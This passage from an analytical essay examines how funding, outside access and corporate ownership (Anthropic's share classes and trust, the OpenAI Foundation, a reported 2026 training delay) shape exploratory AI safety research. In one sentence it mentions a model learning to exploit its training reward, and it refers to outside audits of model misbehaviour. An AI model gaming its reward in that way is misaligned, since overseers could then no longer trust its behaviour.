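Philanthropic programmes are similar in size. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through an open call for proposals, and Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million to 27 projects. ARIA's £59 million for safety by design is larger than either, but together these sums are a small fraction of what investors have invested in SSI.

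OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. A lab may be more willing to fund outside researchers than to give its own exploratory teams chips that a product team wants. Joint funding also reduces each lab's incentive to wait and copy the others, since several labs share the cost and all can use the published results. But a fund that relies on such gifts could lose them if the labs change their minds, and a grant that ends after a year or two gives a scientist much less security than a Hughes appointment.

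### How many people work on interpretability

The best available headcounts suggest that reverse-engineering was not short of people in 2025. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 full-time equivalents for applied work, while a companion entry, *Reverse engineering*, gives 100 to 200 for its field. If these figures are right, reverse-engineering had between 1.7 and 6.7 times as many people.

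The reviewers don't explain in either entry how they reached its figure, and the categories overlap, with Lee Sharkey listed in both. The entry on reverse-engineering also includes a paper on AI agents that audit models, which is closer to applied work. The other entry lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the lists can't be used to count full-time staff.

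The direction of the difference is still plausible, and it supports Nanda and colleagues' argument that more researchers should work on practical problems. But the estimates are for 2025, before Anthropic's team changed its priorities, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Freedom or access

Whether leaving a lab hurts a research programme depends largely on what the programme needs to study. Cammarata could do his work on open models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. Anyone with enough chips can inspect every number inside such a model and publish the results without asking permission. An outside researcher studying general questions about how neural networks store and use information may have lost very little by leaving.

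An outsider who wants to know why a company's model misbehaves may need more than the finished model, because the cause could lie in the training data or in a reward that the model learned to exploit. OpenAI is giving its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including earlier versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

Such access comes with conditions. Apollo's team of six will have four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. These terms are reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, and Apollo can tell readers when the terms have weakened its conclusions. But Apollo needs OpenAI's permission to come back, which reduces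 its independence as an outside group.

Exploratory research that needs very large training runs is the hardest to move outside the large labs. A university can't afford the runs, and a lab is unlikely to lend thousands of chips to visitors. Superalignment's plan to build an automated alignment researcher would have needed that much compute. Of the outside organisations described here, only SSI has raised enough money for such work, and it did so by promising to build superintelligence itself. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to pursue research that was hard to do there, faces the same problem with work on capabilities.

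### Exploring with customers to satisfy

New companies often become less exploratory as they grow older. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products, and Anthropic's founders described it as a safety research company nearly two years before it released Claude. Both still do exploratory research, but they now have to fit it around products that millions of people use.

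Goodfire has one advantage over chatbot companies, which can sell a better chatbot without understanding how it works. Goodfire sells an understanding of how models work, so a basic discovery could improve all its products. Cammarata's essay is encouraging here, because Goodfire let him spend many months on a question about an old image model when the company already had paying customers.

Those customers may not need such discoveries, though. Google DeepMind's team found that simple probes and steering vectors often did as well as more ambitious methods. If the same is true for the problems Goodfire's customers bring, the company can satisfy its customers without reverse-engineering anything, and each contract will make its researchers better at the simple tools. Bellcore, the laboratory the regional telephone companies inherited, had to change its research radically once it needed outside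 customers.

Goodfire could guard against this by funding some research with investors' money and letting those researchers decline customer work. The OpenAI agreement will be an early test. If Goodfire's best people spend 2027 debugging OpenAI's training runs and Cammarata's technical results keep slipping, customers will have begun to set its research agenda.

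## Ownership as protection: Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation and the effect of going public

Investors, like customers, can change what a company researches. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but left control with its founders and an independent trust. OpenAI is still private, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. Both structures are meant to let the company put its mission ahead of profit, which could include paying for research that no customer wants.

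### Research after a stock-market listing

A firm may go public just after its best discovery, in which case its research would decline afterwards even if going public did no harm. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this by comparing firms that completed an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public, with firms that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private.

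The two groups could still differ, since a firm with weak technology may withdraw because investors show little interest. Bernstein therefore relied on chance movements in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index. If the index falls after a firm files, while its bankers are collecting orders for the shares, the firm is much more likely to call off the sale. Almost a third of the offerings abandoned between 1985 and 2003 date from 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

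As a made-up example, suppose 90 of every 100 firms that file in a rising market go public, compared with 70 of every 100 that file in a falling one, and that the later patents of all the firms that filed in the rising market are on average 8 per cent worse. If the market's brief swing affected research only by changing which firms went public, the 20 extra listings must account for the whole difference. That would mean going public lowered those firms' patent quality by an average of 8 ÷ 0.20, or 40 per cent.

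Bernstein found roughly the same thing. The average quality of a firm's patents, measured by how often other patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent in the five years after a listing. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), put the fall at 50 per cent. Firms that stayed private saw no such fall. Skilled inventors left the newly public firms, and the work of those who stayed got worse, by 48 per cent according to the think tank Third Way. The firms also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, much as Roche has filled its pipeline with acquisitions.

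Similar departures are a plausible risk for Anthropic, because early inventors at these firms often left after selling their shares, and Anthropic's early researchers can now sell theirs. The comparison is limited, since these firms went public decades ago, none was a frontier lab, and patents differ from alignment papers. The field might not suffer if researchers left, because one rich enough to pay for a slow project can be more patient than any lab. But the lab would still lose someone who might have argued for that project from inside.

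### Companies that belong to foundations

In Denmark, nonprofits called industrial foundations control several large companies. The foundations behind the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg each own less than a third of the shares but hold about three-quarters of the votes. Industrial foundations have no heirs and rarely sell their shares, so they can wait longer for returns.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned firms borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other firms. Some of this may be selection, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already doing well. A firm can also be patient without exploring much. Novo Nordisk has worked mainly on diabetes since the 1920s, and its patience led to successful drugs in or near that field. Its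 scientists began work on the hormone GLP-1 in the early 1990s, got their first drug based on it approved in 2009, and later produced Ozempic and Wegovy.

Carlsberg is closer to what a safety researcher would want. Its founder, J. C. Jacobsen, opened a laboratory in 1875 and set up a foundation the next year to run it. The laboratory's scientists learned to grow pure yeast, which helped the brewery at once, and in 1909 one of them introduced the pH scale, which chemists everywhere now use. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's directors from its own members. Scientists therefore hold the controlling vote in the brewing company, and they can recognise when a research programme is slow but still good.

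Owners with long horizons can also lose patience. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out Novo Nordisk's chair and independent directors after the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The company had just begun cutting 9,000 jobs, and that autumn it gave up its research on cell therapy, including a possible treatment for type 1 diabetes.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

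Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its purpose, quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A purpose in a charter has little force if shareholders choose all the directors, so in 2023 the company gave a trust the power to elect some of them. The trust would at first elect one director of five, then two, then three. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'.

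The offering added a second layer of control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describe the five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
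| E | Employees | Certain specified protections | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board | No |

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing control. If most of them can't agree, their share of the vote follows the public's vote. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date.

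Founder control is popular in technology, and Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that link it to higher stock returns. Since 1980, technology firms that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. But founders can demand extra votes when investors are desperate to buy, so better firms may be more likely to have founder control in the first place, and stock returns don't measure how research fared at these firms.

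### What the filing says about money and safety

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the prospectus still made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible and understated how much it would pay for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who believed the filing would want every available researcher working on the current model paradigm.

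*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases alone equal more than six years of sales.

A listed company must report what it spends on research and development, but accounting rules allow a single total. At a frontier lab, that total can double because training runs get bigger, even as exploratory safety research shrinks. Now that Anthropic publishes its revenue, outsiders could at least work out what a pledge like Lucent's to Bell Labs would require. One per cent of revenue would have been $168 million for that quarter.

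### Who at Anthropic could defend a research budget?

The trustees have real power over who sits on the board, but Popular AI reports that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could defend a research programme only by choosing directors who would defend it. Four of the five trustee seats are filled: Neil Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Stubbs understands long-horizon research, as does Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board in April 2026. But none of these people has made a career of alignment research, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

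A trustee could defend an interpretability budget only after learning that it was shrinking. But the board gets its information from the same managers who would have made the cut, and they could truthfully report that total safety staff had grown.

The founders have far more information. Christopher Olah, one of the seven, pioneered efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks. Dario Amodei, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, also has the authority to set budgets. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So Anthropic has people with the power and knowledge to protect exploratory research from shareholders.

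But nobody outside that group can protect the research from the founders. Andy Grove understood Intel's business better than anyone and still narrowed it. Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards work that would be useful within 18 months while Olah and Amodei were in charge, before the company had had public shareholders for three weeks. The ownership structure had nothing to do with this change, which may have been wise.

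### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, which is more than Anthropic's trust can do. According to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

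The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can order safeguards or halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor who studies how to make AI systems robust, and he may observe the company's board meetings. But because the committee's power concerns releases, it will mostly want applied safety research, and it can't order anyone to start a five-year project.

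Kolter was also the only Foundation director at the time of the restructuring who did not sit on the company's board, so the other directors, including Sam Altman, were supervising themselves. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that Danish companies did better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management, which counts against OpenAI's arrangement.

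OpenAI's history is also evidence against relying on nonprofit control to protect safety research. The nonprofit already controlled the company when the Superalignment team was short of chips. Its board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but failed within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. If a board can't replace the chief executive, it is unlikely to win a dispute with him over one team's computing budget.

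The Foundation could do more for exploratory research with its money. It has said it will spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI, hundreds of times the £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth more than $80 billion at the first day's closing price. If either body funded slow alignment research outside the labs, no product team could take the money, though the researchers would still need access to the labs' models.

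### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

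The transfer is large for a safety department. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If safety teams still made up less than 5 per cent of them, as Arb Research estimated for 2025, fewer than about 250 people worked on safety, and another 100 would increase that number by at least two-fifths. Some of the 100 went to security, which that estimate may not have counted. Press reports also differ on the number transferred. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) notes that Ars Technica counted dozens of people from pretraining, who would stay in their new jobs indefinitely, and more than 100 others.

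Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Both assessments can be right, because a company can lose customers during a six-week delay even if the technology arrives at nearly the same time.

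In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The staff transfers are stronger evidence that the pause was sincere, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the delay without moving its best engineers.

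Anthropic was selling more than ever and had just taken on public shareholders, yet it moved people from building models to making them safer. This is good evidence against the crudest version of crowding out.

### Is the added work exploratory?

Most of it appears to be applied. The tasks in the TechCrunch report are finding and fixing vulnerabilities, building restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, and cleaning the data and reinforcement-learning environments that shape a model's behaviour. The first three are security engineering, and the last is alignment work, but on the model Anthropic plans to train in January. People working to a deadline six weeks away are unlikely to begin a project with a distant and uncertain payoff.

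The existing alignment team has some room for slower work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes two main activities: training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing and overseeing models. Two of the three items it features are investigations of things models did wrong. The third, *The persona selection model*, looks more like basic science. People who move to such a team indefinitely might eventually take on longer projects, but engineers who have spent years on reinforcement learning will at first be most useful where their present skills apply.

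Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and using it for research to improve later models. Lifland thinks this could matter more than the six-week delay. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept up the wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Safety researchers can test a new model in two weeks, but that is far too little time to develop a new theory of what goes on inside it.

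A short planning horizon explains this pattern at least as well as commercial pressure does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down on the grounds that AI is passing human abilities in one field after another and "everything is happening faster". A lab that believes this should want to secure its next model first.

Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, in which careful people using roughly today's methods can make AI safe. If the theory is right, Anthropic assigned its staff to the right work. Lifland thinks the problem needs many years of slower progress. In that case, the missing ideas would have to come from exploratory research,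 and these decisions added little of it.

### Do profit incentives outlast the structure?

Sceptics argue that a frontier lab has to behave like any other profit-seeking company, whatever its charter says. It has to pay for vast amounts of computing power, and if it gives up too much revenue it will fall behind and lose its influence. Anthropic's leases make this argument stronger than its share structure suggests. The founders can outvote the other shareholders, but the company still has to pay its leases, and a few bad quarters could force them to cut work that earns nothing, as Lucent cut Bell Labs.

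Anthropic's record partly supports the sceptics. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company was then worth about $4 billion, and that people in the field compared such policies to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The third version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including this change, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

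For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision.

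In his fuller reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had backed a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its models and refused to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that some of the episodes Calvin had raised could have gone better, but defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly, though in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

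In the reply, Amodei also gives a theory of how one company's sacrifices spread to others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This could help exploratory research more than the ownership structure does, because talented researchers care a great deal about the freedom to follow an idea. But it would work only while Anthropic visibly offered more of that freedom than its rivals, and an 18-month limit on most interpretability projects makes the company less attractive to researchers who want it.

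The delay shows that the founders are willing to give up some speed, but not that anything obliges them to. They have not yet had to do so while investors were angry. AiSeek, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement. The founders' 50.1 per cent will matter more if the share price halves and analysts begin to question the purpose of the slow projects. By then, some of the researchers who could have explained those projects may have sold their stock and left.
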